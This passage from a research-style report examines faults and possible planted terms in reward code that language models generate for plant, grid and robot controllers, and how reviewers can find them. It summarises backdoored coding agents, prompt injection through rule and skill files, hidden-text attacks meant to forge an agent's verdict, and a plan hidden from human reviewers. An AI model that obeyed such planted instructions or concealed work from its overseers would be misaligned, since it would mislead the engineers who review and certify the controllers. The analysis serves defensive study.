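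Because no score can exceed 100, the other methods must have averaged 34 or less. The percentage gain also depends on where the scale puts zero. Suppose the others averaged 20 and ARBO scored 58.6. If zero were an immediate blackout instead of doing nothing, those scores would be 120 and 158.6, and the gain would fall from 193% to 32%. The number of completed runs is easier to interpret. ARBO's controller finished more of the 16 four-week scenarios than any other, one other method finished a few, and the remaining four finished none.

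Two features of the test probably make the scores higher than they would be on new data. The policies weren't trained on the 16 scenarios, but the search used the scores on them to choose among 128 candidates. The search also trained each candidate with only one random seed, so part of the winner's score may be luck. Both problems apply to all six methods and shouldn't bias the comparison between them much.

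The score also has no separate penalty for overloads. In the simulator, a line can exceed its limit for two steps without being disconnected, and a controller that often allowed this would lose points only through higher energy losses or an eventual blackout.

Each candidate's policy also trained for only 10,240 steps, about 36 days of simulated operation. A state that occurs in 1% of steps would come up only about 100 times, which may be too few for a conditional term to change the policy. As with the tank, a longer run on the winning reward could teach the policy behaviour that the search never scored.

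For traffic signals, Li and colleagues used a standard simulator with four road networks, three of them modelled on real streets in German cities. Each junction has its own learner, and the score is the average delay in the best of 40 training episodes. All the methods ended at nearly the same level, and ARBO's final result was 0.95 times the average of the others. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent's careful reading of past failures helps most when the simulator gives little feedback. Delay can be measured at every step, whereas the grid score is available only after a blackout or at the end of a scenario.

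ARBO also depends on a capable language model. With one model that doesn't reason before it answers, the search gained almost nothing and, on most tasks, used its whole budget without finding a reward that beat the reference.

### Faults in generated rewards

Crashes are the easiest faults to count in reward code. In a peer-reviewed paper, Xie and colleagues found errors such as bad syntax or arrays of incompatible shapes in about 10% of generated rewards. The rate fell to almost zero when they ran each reward and returned any error message to the model for correction. A reward that runs but scores the wrong thing produces no error message, so this method does not catch it.

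**Wrong variable or unit.** Suppose the tank's level is a number from 0 to 1 and the model writes a penalty for `level > 90`, as though it were a percentage. The code runs, but the penalty never applies. Like the misplaced alarm limit, the missing penalty is a hidden term if it changes what the controller learns. The training curve for this penalty would be flat at zero, but a correct penalty would have nearly the same curve if the level rarely rose above 0.9.

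**Wrong sign or shape.** An example that Ma and colleagues print to show how Eureka edits its rewards seems to contain a fault of this kind. The task is for a robot hand to turn an object. The earlier version adds the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip to the reward, so the hand would earn more by keeping its fingers away. The later version replaces this with a term that shrinks with distance. But it also adds an "angular velocity penalty", which applies only when the object's speed of rotation ω is above 0.5:

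penalty = 0.2 · exp(−5(ω − 0.5))

The penalty jumps from 0 to 0.2 at the threshold, then falls to 0.016 at ω = 1 and nearly vanishes at higher speeds. Someone who read only its name would expect it to grow with speed. This shape may suit a task in which the object has to turn, but its effect on the policy is unclear. In this example, the search corrected one odd term and added another in the same reward.

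Indirect evidence suggests that language models write reward terms that are the wrong size, or that do nothing, often enough for correcting them to matter. When Ma and colleagues withheld the separate values of the terms and gave the model only the task metric, the average score on the nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

**Missing terms.** One of Xie and colleagues' rewards for opening a door left out the change in the door's position, and the policy learned poorly. In another case, the generated reward left out the final stage of steadying the door, and the policy learned faster than with the expert's reward. A search would discard the first reward and select the second, even though a designer might have wanted the door steady.

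**Misleading descriptions.** RF-Agent asks the model to describe its design idea before writing the code. Gao and colleagues found that the code can differ from the idea, either because the model changed the code while fixing an error or because the two never matched. They therefore have the model write a new description from the finished code. A reviewer who relies on the original description could approve code that computes a different reward.

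**Exploited proxies.** In a crowd simulation with unpredictable pedestrians, EvoNav's robot reached its goal in 93.2% of runs and collided in 4.5%, compared with 89.4% and 7.9% for a strong earlier method with a hand-written reward. But it spent 7.71% of its time in places where people were about to walk, compared with 4.18% for the earlier method. When pedestrians were more predictable, the figures were 8.89% and 3.06%. Zhao and colleagues class this as a secondary measure. Rewards from the two other automated methods they compared had the same weakness, which suggests that optimising for success and collisions allowed the robot to crowd people more.

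Ma and colleagues found something similar with a simulated humanoid. When a person described the desired gait in words, the humanoid ran slightly slower than with the reward selected using the metric, but most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred its gait. The gait was also safer and more stable.

Human designers make many mistakes too. Ma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Booth and colleagues in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were suboptimal. The papers on generated rewards mostly measure performance in ordinary runs, so they don't show whether language models introduce hidden terms more often than people do. Three of the newest, on ARBO, EvoNav and R²E, appear to be preprints that have not been peer reviewed. These faults were unintentional, and deliberate insertion is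 a separate problem.

### Use outside simulators

None of these papers reports a working plant or grid controller trained on generated reward code. The grid and traffic results come entirely from simulators. Xie and colleagues' robot arm comes closest to real use, but it was a laboratory demonstration with two simple tasks.

This is weak evidence that no such controller exists, because developers rarely ship the reward code. To find out, an operator has to ask the developer for the reward file and its history.

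## Whether language models open a new way to insert hidden terms

The faults in generated rewards described so far were accidents. Reward search might also let someone plant a term on purpose without ever opening the reward file. The argument for this has four premises:

1. An outsider can influence what the language model writes, either through its *weights* (the numbers it learned in training) or through the files, examples and instructions it reads.
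2. A reward search trains policies on many candidate rewards that nobody reads.
3. Selection by task metric keeps a candidate with an extra term if the term doesn't lower the metric.
4. The winning reward gets little scrutiny.

If all four hold, a planted term could shape a plant's controller although nobody on the team wrote it or saw it.

No one appears to have tested this chain. A test would require planting a term in reward code that a language model writes for a control task, then measuring how often the term survives selection and review. Surveys of robot security don't cover the question. Gong and colleagues classified 96 papers, collected up to June 2026, by which of seven parts of a robot system was at risk, and neither the reward nor the training code is one of the seven. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) covers backdoors, injected instructions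 and *jailbreaks* (prompts that get a model past its safety rules), but focuses on models that plan a robot's actions while it operates.

Premise 1 therefore rests on analogy with other kinds of code. Premise 3 rests on toy calculations and on policies that researchers trained on altered rewards without a language model. Premises 2 and 4 have more direct evidence because researchers describe their own search procedures, but companies that build controllers may work differently.

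### Influence through the model's weights

Many teams use *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, modify and republish. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in two such models and ran them as *coding agents*, which work on software projects. When a trigger appeared in the material the agent was reading, it ran a command the attackers had chosen, in up to 96.2% of attempts. Implanting the backdoor made the models worse at ordinary coding, but further training restored that ability, and some backdoored models then did better than the originals on standard tests. A team that picks a model by its test scores could therefore choose a compromised one.

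A malicious command does its damage as soon as it runs, whereas a hidden reward term works only through a training run. Wu and Sang (2024), in *A Disguised Wolf Is More Harmful Than a Toothless Tiger*, studied a slightly closer case by training five code models to add malicious code to programs that still did what the user asked. They measured the share of programs passing their tests that also contained working malicious code, a measure that would suit a reward search well. However, the added code had nothing to do with the user's task. A reward term has to use the task's variables and be the right size, which is harder.

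Checking a downloaded model for such behaviour is difficult. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) summarise a US intelligence research programme on backdoors that began in 2020. They consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the outside data and models it uses. They also conclude that nobody can yet remove a known backdoor and be certain that the model is clean, and that large language models have made traditional detection methods obsolete.

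### Influence through what the model reads

An attacker who can't change the model may still be able to change its instructions. Coding agents read *rule files*, which hold standing instructions for a project, and developers often download these from public collections. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, added malicious instructions to such files to make the agent use the attackers' package in place of a common one. The packages were harmless stand-ins on a private server. On average across five packages and five models, the generated code imported the attackers' package in 79.29% of tasks, and in 67.68% it also ran successfully and called the package.

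Wang and colleagues compare these rates with 14.99% and 11.35% for a simpler attack and report a fivefold or sixfold improvement. But the best older method in their results averaged about 45% and 34% over the same settings, so the improvement is closer to twofold. The five models were also fairly small, and the researchers had switched off the steps at which a person confirms the agent's actions. That last condition is realistic for a reward search, which usually runs unattended.

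Attack success rates vary a lot between models. *Poisoned Skills* (2026) tested attacks through *skill files*, which tell an agent how to do a particular kind of task. These attacks succeeded 45% of the time on average and up to 68.9%, compared with almost never for benign prompts. The most susceptible model was about five times as easy to attack as the least susceptible.

The experiment closest to premise 1 used language models that are now old. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (*Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*, 2024) altered some of the worked examples shown to a model before it wrote a robot-control program. The programs behaved normally until a certain object came into view. In a simulated household, the planted behaviour appeared in 82.5% of attempts, and the robot's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 18% to 16%. In a simulator for handling objects, the planted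 behaviour appeared in 83.3% of attempts, and accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

These results show that altered examples can make a model write control code with a conditional defect, but the setup favoured the attackers. By default they altered half of the examples. They also supplied the function that contained the defect, so the model only had to call it. The household robot failed at most ordinary tasks even without the attack, so a planted defect had little room to lower its performance. The program controlled the robot directly, so the defect didn't have to survive a training run or comparison with other candidates.

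### Attacks outside the laboratory

Actual attempts seem to be rare so far. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million discussion items on the code-hosting site GitHub for text that an agent receives but a human reader can't see on the page. They found 43 attacks. Nineteen tried to steal secrets such as access tokens, sixteen tried to make the agent do a side job, and eight tried to forge the agent's verdict on a contribution. One of the side jobs, a feature request that concealed a backdoor, is the closest to a planted term. None of the goals they list involves reward code.

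When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them and the other four carried out none. So the high rates in the laboratory studies probably overstate the danger to a team that uses a strong model on mostly ordinary public text. It is hard to say by how much, because the two kinds of study differ. Wang and colleagues refined their instructions automatically before testing them, which the people posting on GitHub may not have done. Nakibly and Babo counted only hidden text, so their figures exclude visible instructions in shared rule files.

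### Why not edit the reward by hand?

Someone who can change a team's model or instruction files can often change the reward file too, and editing it directly is simpler and more reliable than hoping a model writes the right lines. Language models therefore seem to add little to what an insider, such as an engineer at the vendor, could already do, except that the version history attributes a generated line to a tool and not to the person who influenced it.

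The objection is weaker when the attacker is an outsider. The publisher of a popular model or rule file doesn't need an account on the team's systems, because the team downloads the file itself. Syros and colleagues assume, however, that once the model is public, the attacker can't choose who uses it or in what software. This route could therefore reach many teams, but it is badly suited to attacking one particular plant.

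An outsider can also attack a policy without using reward code. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* points out that many teams train their policies with other people's simulators or cloud services, and its attack through the simulator doesn't need to observe the rewards. A team that secured its reward search but not its simulator would still be vulnerable to this attack.

### Candidates that nobody reads

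The second premise is the best documented. Ma and colleagues generated 400 candidates for each task, which at 30 lines each comes to 12,000 lines of code. According to *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), Eureka uses large batches to reduce the chance of ending up with a faulty or ineffective reward. It scores the candidates instead of checking each one's code. People can add comments to improve the rewards, but the search runs without their input.

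The final controller learns only from the winning candidate, so leaving the losing ones unread matters less than it may seem. A hidden term in a losing candidate can still reach the winner in systems that reuse earlier candidates, such as ARBO, whose agent can read all of them. Every candidate also runs on the team's computers, so a malicious one could do harm even if no policy learns from it.

An unread term is useful to an attacker only if it has the effect the attacker wants, and writing such a term takes knowledge of the plant. The attacker needs to know which states are dangerous, what the variables mean and what units the code uses for them. The term also has to exceed the action gap. Someone who publishes a general-purpose rule file doesn't have this knowledge.

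The language model gets some of this knowledge during the search, because it reads the simulator code that defines the states and actions. Ma and colleagues add that a team without the source code can supply the same information in another form. In principle, a model with a backdoor could apply a general aim to whatever variables it found in that information.

But knowing the variables is not enough to choose the size of a term. Ma and colleagues deliberately leave the simulation's internal workings out of their script, so the model has to guess how the plant responds. In the policy experiments, attackers adjusted the size of their rewards over several training runs, or updated them as training went on. An outsider who has published a file gets no such feedback. The objection therefore seems right about precise sabotage of a particular plant, but it is less convincing about crude damage,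 because making a controller fail somewhere takes much less knowledge than making it do something specific.

### Whether selection removes the term

Selection by task metric can do more than fail to notice a term. Take the bonus of 0.06 for waiting in a high tank, and suppose that one candidate in five contains it and that every test run begins with a normal tank. The bonus then has no effect on the score, so the winner of the first round contains it with a probability of 20%. The next candidates are edited versions of that winner. Suppose an edit keeps the bonus nine times out of ten, and adds it one time in five if it is missing. The probability that the winner contains the bonus is then

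0.9 · 0.2 + 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.34

in the second round, and 55% in the fifth. The term has become more common than it was in the code the model first wrote, although the search never favoured it. Both editing rates are invented for the example, and no one seems to have measured them for real reward code.

If even one test run in 100 starts with a high tank, candidates without the bonus score about one point higher. If the candidates don't differ in any other way, one with the bonus then wins only if all 16 in the round contain it. Noise in real scores could hide such a small gap, though.

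The main reason to doubt premise 3 is that the term may not affect the trained policy. A state rare enough for the tests to miss will also be rare in training, so the policy may never learn the behavior that the term rewards. The tank learner needed about 118,000 runs before it preferred to wait, whereas ARBO's grid policies trained for only 10,240 steps. The language model may also delete the term between rounds, since a term that averages almost zero looks useless in the feedback.

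A term strong enough to be learned may also harm performance on the intended task too much. In experiments by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, half of the settings for the two-legged robot reduced ordinary return by a fifth or more, and a search would probably have discarded those policies.

However, training usually involves far more runs than testing. If one run in 100 begins with a high tank in both, a test of 16 runs has an 85% chance of missing the high state, and a test of 100 runs has a 37% chance. The 118,000 training runs would include about 1,180 high starts. A hidden term can therefore affect what the controller learns without its effect appearing in testing, and longer training makes this easier. The CartPole controller trained with a fixed penalty is a real example. It scored almost perfectly in ordinary runs, so a search that tested only those runs would have found no reason to reject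 it.

Existing results are therefore not enough to estimate how often a term would survive a real search. The rate depends on the size of the term, the length of training and the starting states of the tests, and the team controls only the last two.

### Scrutiny of the winning reward

In the searches described earlier, the program returns the reward with the best score, and no person has to approve the code. The researchers did read some of the rewards afterwards, but for a research paper rather than to approve them. Ma and colleagues used the "penalty" that shrinks as the object turns faster to show how the search edits rewards, and did not warn readers that its shape was odd.

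These papers were meant to show that a search can find good rewards, so their lack of an approval step is weak evidence about practice in industry. A company that must certify a controller may well have an engineer read the final reward, which is only a few dozen lines long.

Such a company probably also has ordinary software controls. It may restrict who can change the repository, approve outside packages before use and run generated code in isolation. Some of these controls would work here. In Nakibly and Babo's replay, none of the attacks succeeded once the researchers stripped the hidden comments from the text. ARBO already isolates its agent.

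A reward search can get around the usual checks on where code came from. The team runs the search on its own computers, so a check on outside code would not flag the winning reward. The rule file that influenced the reward is plain text, and the team may not think of it as a dependency. *Poisoned Skills* argues that an agent's configuration files should be treated as an attack target in their own right. Automatic scanning of those files isn't reliable yet. Wang and colleagues found that the detectors they tried either missed most of the malicious rule files or raised many false alarms.

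Honest projects can also make hidden instructions look normal. Nakibly and Babo found 374 cases of hidden text steering what an AI system writes, and about 11% of them were plans that the projects had deliberately hidden from human reviewers. In one contribution to a widely used data-analysis project, the plan began with a note that the plan was invisible to human reviewers. Stripping all hidden comments would stop this, but it would also disable the hidden markers that many projects use to coordinate their own agents.

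None of these gaps is specific to language models, and a team could close most of them by treating models, instruction files and generated rewards as strictly as code from an outside contractor. Whether teams do this is unknown. A team that neither does this nor reads the winning reward carefully is exposed to planted terms, but it is more clearly exposed to accidental ones, which can arise without an attacker or any knowledge of the controlled system.

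It also helps to record which model version a search used and which files the model read. Without this record, a team that discovers a hidden term will struggle to tell a model's mistake from an attack. Reese and colleagues encountered a similar problem with AI models in general, which can develop exploitable weaknesses just by learning false shortcuts from their training data. ARBO's saved versions and notes provide part of such a record, but the same agent writes both the notes and the rewards, so the notes are poor evidence about whether something influenced the agent.

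## What review of reward code can find

A team can check its reward code in many ways, from reading the file line by line to retraining the controller without one of the terms. These checks differ in how much work they take and in what they can prove. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review article posted online in August without peer review, sorts the evidence for a reward into five levels. The last column applies these levels to the tank reward with the bonus of 0.06 for waiting in a high tank.

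| Level | Question | Tank reward with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Format validity | Can the training program parse the code? | Passes |
| Execution validity | Does the code run on real states without errors, infinite values or side effects? | Passes |
| Semantic validity | Does the reward rise and fall with real progress on the task? | Fails if someone compares a drained tank with one left high |
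| Behavioural validity | Does a policy trained on the reward do what the designers want? | Fails if a test starts with a high tank |
| Structural assurance | Does the form of the reward rule out some kinds of error? | Fails if the team allows only potential-based additions |

Meeting one level in the table doesn't imply meeting those above it. A shaping term can have a mathematical guarantee and still be based on the wrong idea of progress. The review proposes the levels to sort evidence and does not test how many faults each one catches. For example, Xie and colleagues' method for repairing reward code that crashes gives evidence only for the two weakest levels.

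### Reading the code against a written objective

The easiest check needs only the reward file and a written statement of what the controller should do. For each term, the reviewer asks which part of the statement it serves, and whether its sign, size and condition fit. For the tank, the statement might be "keep the level normal, and drain the tank when it is high". A reviewer should notice in under a minute that the bonus for waiting works against this aim, while the penalty of 0.05 supports it. With only the code, the reviewer could think the bonus was there to protect the valve.

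Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight checks of this kind in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They applied them to 19 published papers on training driving controllers and studied ten of these closely, mostly by writing to the researchers who had designed the rewards.

| Check | What counts as a failure | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of behaving instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that this is harmless | 13 of 19 used shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
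| Preference order | The reward ranks two runs differently from people | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more risk than people do | All 9 |
| Loopholes | The trained policy behaves badly in a way the reward pays for | No blatant cases |
| Missing attributes | A desired outcome is not in the reward | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
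| Trial and error | The designers adjusted the reward until the policy looked good | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits the full reward, the discount, the ending rules or the step length | 9 of 10 |

Knox and colleagues treat failing any of the first four checks as a fault in the reward, and failing any of the others as a warning.

For the preference check, they compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well for half its route and then crashes. They added up the rewards for each run by hand, so they didn't need to train anything. For the risk check, they asked how likely a trip must be to succeed before the reward favours driving over staying parked. That probability p solves

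G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

where G is the total reward of a run. Even a large penalty can be very lenient by this measure. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, give a toy example in which success scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −50. This gives p = 50/60, so the reward favours driving as long as no more than one trip in six ends in a crash. Of the nine driving rewards, the most cautious would approve a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17.

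Knox and colleagues calculated these figures without discounting, although nearly all the papers used it, and one of the rewards was for a racing video game. Deciding what counts as shaping also takes judgement. But an error factor of 2,000 is large enough to allow for such adjustments.

The preference check works well for hidden terms if the reviewer thinks of the right pair of runs to compare. For the tank, a reviewer could compare a run that drains at once with one that never drains. The reward code would score them 9.95 and 10.1, even though draining at once is better. Crashing is an obvious hazard for a car, but a term that applies only when one particular line is out for maintenance would show up only if someone wrote down a run with that line out.

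Reward search fails the trial-and-error check because it automates trial and error. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error only for shaping terms kept separate from the true reward, or when designers revise their view of what the task requires after watching the policy. They also suspect that designers usually train longer on the final reward than they did while adjusting it, so the effects of the extra training are unknown. ARBO's short training runs raise the same concern.

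### Automatic analysis of the source code

Programmers find common mistakes with *static analysis*, in which a tool inspects code without running it. In *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs*, Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues (2021) built such a tool, DRLinter, after collecting real mistakes from GitHub and a question-and-answer site for programmers. They went through 761 discussions and found 27 faults specific to deep reinforcement learning, of 11 types, including forgetting to advance the simulator, failing to detect the end of a run, exploring too little and updating the wrong network.

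None of the 11 fault types concerns the content of the reward. Nikanjam and colleagues surveyed 19 practitioners about the list, and three mentioned problems with how people define the task, including the reward. The researchers considered these problems not directly related to program faults. That boundary is reasonable for a fault-finding tool, but it excludes hidden terms.

DRLinter turns a program into a graph of its main parts and applies one rule per fault type. For instance, it reports a fault if the program sets up a simulator and never advances it. It found the fault that the researchers had planted in each of 15 programs. In six real faulty programs, it found 75% of the faults and raised no false alarms. The researchers modelled the planted faults on the same real examples that inspired the rules, so the results are weak evidence of how well the tool finds new kinds of fault. The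 tool also handles only one training algorithm, DQN, and programs written with two libraries.

The two lines that add the tank's bonus are valid code, and no general rule could mark them as wrong, because that depends on what the tank is for. A simpler tool could still save reviewers time by listing every condition, variable and constant the reward file uses. Reviewers could then see a condition on a quantity that isn't in the written objective, or code that reads the clock, a file or the learner's own values.

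### How often reviewers catch a flaw

The driving papers offer some indirect evidence about human reviewers. Most appeared at leading robotics or machine-learning venues, so both the designers and the peer reviewers had approved work whose reward scored a crash above staying parked. But peer reviewers judge a whole paper and may never see the reward code, which some papers did not fully describe. An engineer checking only the reward would presumably do better.

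Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose reward functions for a small task in which an agent has to manage hunger and thirst. The practitioners chose rewards that produced good policies 41% more often when they had a score showing how well each reward agreed with a person's preferences than when they had only the reward functions. Nine of the 11 preferred having the score. At least in this one small task, experts who only read the reward functions missed things that a fairly simple comparison revealed. The study measured how well people choose among rewards, which is easier than noticing that someone has added a line to a good one.

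Language models can also review reward code. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* describes a system for the game Minecraft in which one model writes the reward and another checks its code and logic. The paper doesn't report how many faults the checker catches. If both roles use the same underlying model, the writer and the checker may make the same mistake, such as getting the direction of an axis wrong. Attackers can also target the reviewing model, as in the GitHub attacks that tried to forge an agent's verdict.

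To measure how often reviewers catch faults in reward code, researchers would have to add faults of known size to a set of reward files, mix them with clean files, and count both the faults that reviewers find and the clean files they wrongly reject. They need to count wrong rejections because ordinary reward code is full of conditions. A reviewer who flagged every `if` would catch every hidden term written as an `if` statement, but would also reject many clean files.

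### Running the reward code

The reward is a function, so a reviewer can call it on chosen states and actions without training anything. The tank has only four state-action combinations, so a complete scan takes four calls. The "intended" column comes from the design document.

| State | Action | Intended reward | Reward from the code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal | drain | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
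| normal | wait | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| high | drain | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| high | wait | 0.95 | 1.01 | +0.06 |

The bonus appears at exactly one state-action pair. No ordinary test run has to reach that pair, because the reviewer supplies the state directly.

Testing every combination of inputs quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. A reward that reads the loading of 20 power lines, each tested at ten levels, has 10²⁰ combinations. At a million calls per second, testing them all would take about three million years. Random sampling can handle more variables, but it is likely to miss conditions that few states meet. Suppose a term applies only when three readings are each within a particular 1% of their range. One random state in a million qualifies, so about three million samples give a 95% chance of finding one. With ten such readings, only one random state in 10²⁰ qualifies.

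Reading the code first makes the scan much more practical. A reward often uses only a few of the plant's variables, and its conditions contain the thresholds that matter. A reviewer can then test values just above and below each threshold and combine only the variables that appear in the same condition. This works for short hand-written code, where a reviewer can see which variables interact.

Reviewing code doesn't work when the reward is a neural network trained on data, because such a reward has no terms to read. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) examined a network trained to predict the reward in a small grid game, where an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal square in one of two corners. The network's predictions were accurate on ordinary moves. Michaud and colleagues then tested it on positions that could not occur in the game. It predicted a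 reward of about 1 when they removed the goal, and about 0 when they added a second goal and put the agent on one of them. The network had learned to predict 1 whenever no goal was visible, since an agent standing on the goal covers it.

Policies trained on this faulty reward did almost as well as policies trained on the true one, even in a version of the game with two goals. Michaud and colleagues point out that the fault would become serious if the game contained an object that deleted the goals, because the reward function would reward the agent for finding it. Scanning can therefore show that a reward is wrong, but judging whether the error matters requires knowledge of the controlled system.

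**Branch coverage.** A coverage tool records which lines of code ran during a test and which way each `if` went. If every run of the tank begins at a normal level, the lines inside `if state == "high"` never run, and the coverage report lists them. This helps a reviewer find hidden terms that ordinary operation never reaches. The report also lists the legitimate penalty for a high tank, so the reviewer still has to read the listed code. Coverage misses conditions written without an `if`. The expression `max(0, level - 0.9)` runs at every step even if its value has always been zero, so a team should also record whether each term has ever been non-zero.

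**Logging each term.** *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* recommends checking each term's distribution, extreme values, variance and size relative to the main reward. For a hidden term, the extremes are more useful than the average. In the earlier example, the tank's bonus averaged 0.0006 per step, but its maximum was 0.06, more than the penalty it cancels. A log of how often each term is non-zero, and in which states, would reveal the bonus the first time the controller waited while the tank level was high in a training run.

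**Retraining without a term.** The same review advises testing whether removing a term improves the main task. If the policy does just as well without the term, the team can delete it. This rule alone would remove many hidden terms, but it would also remove legitimate safety penalties, which have no effect on the task metric if the tests never reach the hazard. The comparison therefore has to include the rare states where the hazard occurs. It also requires a training run for each term, and several more to distinguish a real difference from chance.

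Removing one term at a time can miss duplicates. Suppose two engineers have each added a bonus of 0.05 for waiting in a high tank. Either bonus alone exceeds the 0.045 threshold, so the controller keeps waiting whichever one the team removes. Knox and colleagues' check for redundant attributes would find the duplicate, because both terms reward the same thing.

Scenarios that a search has used to choose rewards, like those in ARBO's grid test, no longer provide an independent check. The review recommends holding back some task settings and random seeds for the final evaluation. For a controller, starting states near the limits would be sensible ones to hold back.

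### Comparing two rewards with a single number

Sometimes a reviewer can compare the reward with a second one, such as one that another team wrote from the same design document. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) explains why it is better to compare the rewards themselves than the policies trained on them. Suppose an agent can reach three places, and people prefer A to B and B to C. A reward that ranks them A, C, B will also send the agent to A, so tests in which A is reachable won't reveal the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent will go to C, the place people like least.

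Subtracting the two rewards isn't enough, because harmless shaping can make them look very different. Gleave and colleagues' distance, called EPIC, first puts each reward into a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S, S′ and A are random states and actions drawn from distributions that the reviewer chooses. If someone adds a potential-based term to R, the extra parts cancel out and C(R) stays the same. The distance is then

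D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

where ρ is the correlation between the two standard forms over a chosen sample of transitions, which Gleave and colleagues call the *coverage distribution*. The distance runs from 0 to 1. As *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes, it ignores shaping, constant shifts and changes of scale, none of which affects the best policy.

A correlation is a kind of average, so a rare term can have almost no effect on it. To see this in the tank example, suppose the reward also subtracts 1 for running the drain pump on a normal tank, so that a good controller waits when the tank is normal and drains when it is high. The action gap in the high state is still 0.045. The table gives the EPIC distance between the rewards with and without the 0.06 bonus, with states, actions and next states drawn independently and both actions equally likely.

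| Reward | Half the sampled states high | 1% of the sampled states high |
|---|---|---|
| Tank without the pump cost | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Tank with the pump cost | 0.029 | 0.004 |

In all four cases, the bonus makes waiting in a high tank the best action. Without the pump cost, the EPIC distance is large because the penalty for a high tank is the only other part of the reward that varies. With the pump cost, the distance falls almost to zero because most of the variation comes from normal states, where the two rewards agree. A real plant's reward has many terms that vary all the time, so it is more like the second row.

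Gleave and colleagues do prove a guarantee. Under the honest reward, the policy trained on the other reward can lose at most

16 · K · ‖R‖₂ · D/(1 − γ)

where ‖R‖₂ measures the overall size of the honest reward. K has to be large enough that neither optimal policy makes any transition more than K times as often as the coverage distribution does. If a run begins with a high tank, the controller that waits repeats one transition forever, from high to high. With 1% of sampled states high, that transition has a probability of 0.01 · 0.5 · 0.01, or 1 in 20,000, so K is 20,000 and the bound exceeds 9,000. The actual loss is 0.45, and no return in this example is much above 10. The theorem is still true, but it gives the reviewer no useful limit. Gleave and colleagues recommend choosing a coverage distribution that includes all plausible transitions, and for hidden terms this advice matters more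 than the formula.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, argue that EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the worst possible loss as they define it. They propose a family of distances that give both. One of their standard forms uses any fixed policy π:

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′)]

The advantage of an action a is how much better it is to take a once and then follow the policy π than to follow π throughout. If π drains a high tank, the advantage of waiting there is −0.045 without the bonus and +0.015 with it. The change of sign shows that the bonus changes the best action for a high tank, however rare high tanks are. Scaling each advantage table by its largest value and taking the largest difference between the two gives a distance of 0.06, whatever share of states have a high tank.

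Unlike EPIC, this approach requires the reviewer to know how the plant behaves, because S′ comes from the real transitions. In a large plant, the reviewer would have to estimate V^π from simulated runs, and the estimates would be poorest in states that the runs rarely visit.

When no second reward exists, a reviewer can compare the code with people's judgements. Muslimani and colleagues' score, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, starts with pairs of runs that a person has ranked. It counts the pairs that the reward ranks the same way (P), the pairs it ranks the opposite way (Q), the pairs tied only under the reward (X₀) and the pairs tied only in the person's view (Y₀):

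σ = (P − Q)/√((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

A score σ of 1 means full agreement and −1 means a complete reversal. Suppose an engineer ranks 200 pairs of tank runs, and only one pair compares draining a high tank with leaving it high. The reward with the bonus gets that pair wrong and the other 199 right, so σ = (199 − 1)/200 = 0.99. The wrong pair is the entire finding, but it looks negligible in a score so close to 1. Reviewers should therefore read the list of disagreements before the score.

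The same applies to a second team's version of the reward. The largest single difference between the two versions is more informative than any average, because a reviewer can combine it with Zhang and colleagues' lower threshold to narrow down which decisions could have changed.

### Limiting what reward code can express

A team can make unwanted terms impossible to write instead of searching for them. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* describes several such restrictions, which have different drawbacks.

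The tightest restriction on reward code is a fixed interface, such as Yu and colleagues' set of prewritten terms. Reviewers check the terms once, and after that a new reward is a short list of numbers. But if a tank controller's reward later needs a penalty for pump vibration, someone must write a new term and have it reviewed.

A team can also split the reward into a short core that people approve and a shaping part that anyone may write. The writer of the shaping part supplies only the potential Φ(s), and trusted code computes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). By the shaping theorem, a mistake in Φ can slow down training but cannot change the optimal policy, if the team handles the end of each run correctly. This rule would exclude the tank's bonus, which doesn't come from any potential. The review mentions a 2026 system that uses a vision model to estimate a robot's progress and feeds the estimate through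 this kind of shaping. However, the shaping part can't repair an omission in the core, such as a missing penalty for a high tank.

A *reward machine* describes the task as a small set of stages, with rules for moving between them and a reward for each move. For the tank, the stages could be "normal" and "high", and the reviewer would check a table with a few rows. Reward machines suit tasks with clear steps, such as a start-up sequence, and their rewards can depend on events earlier in the run, which an ordinary reward term can't do. They are awkward for continuous trade-offs like comfort against energy use. The code that decides when the tank counts as "high" is outside the table and needs its own review.

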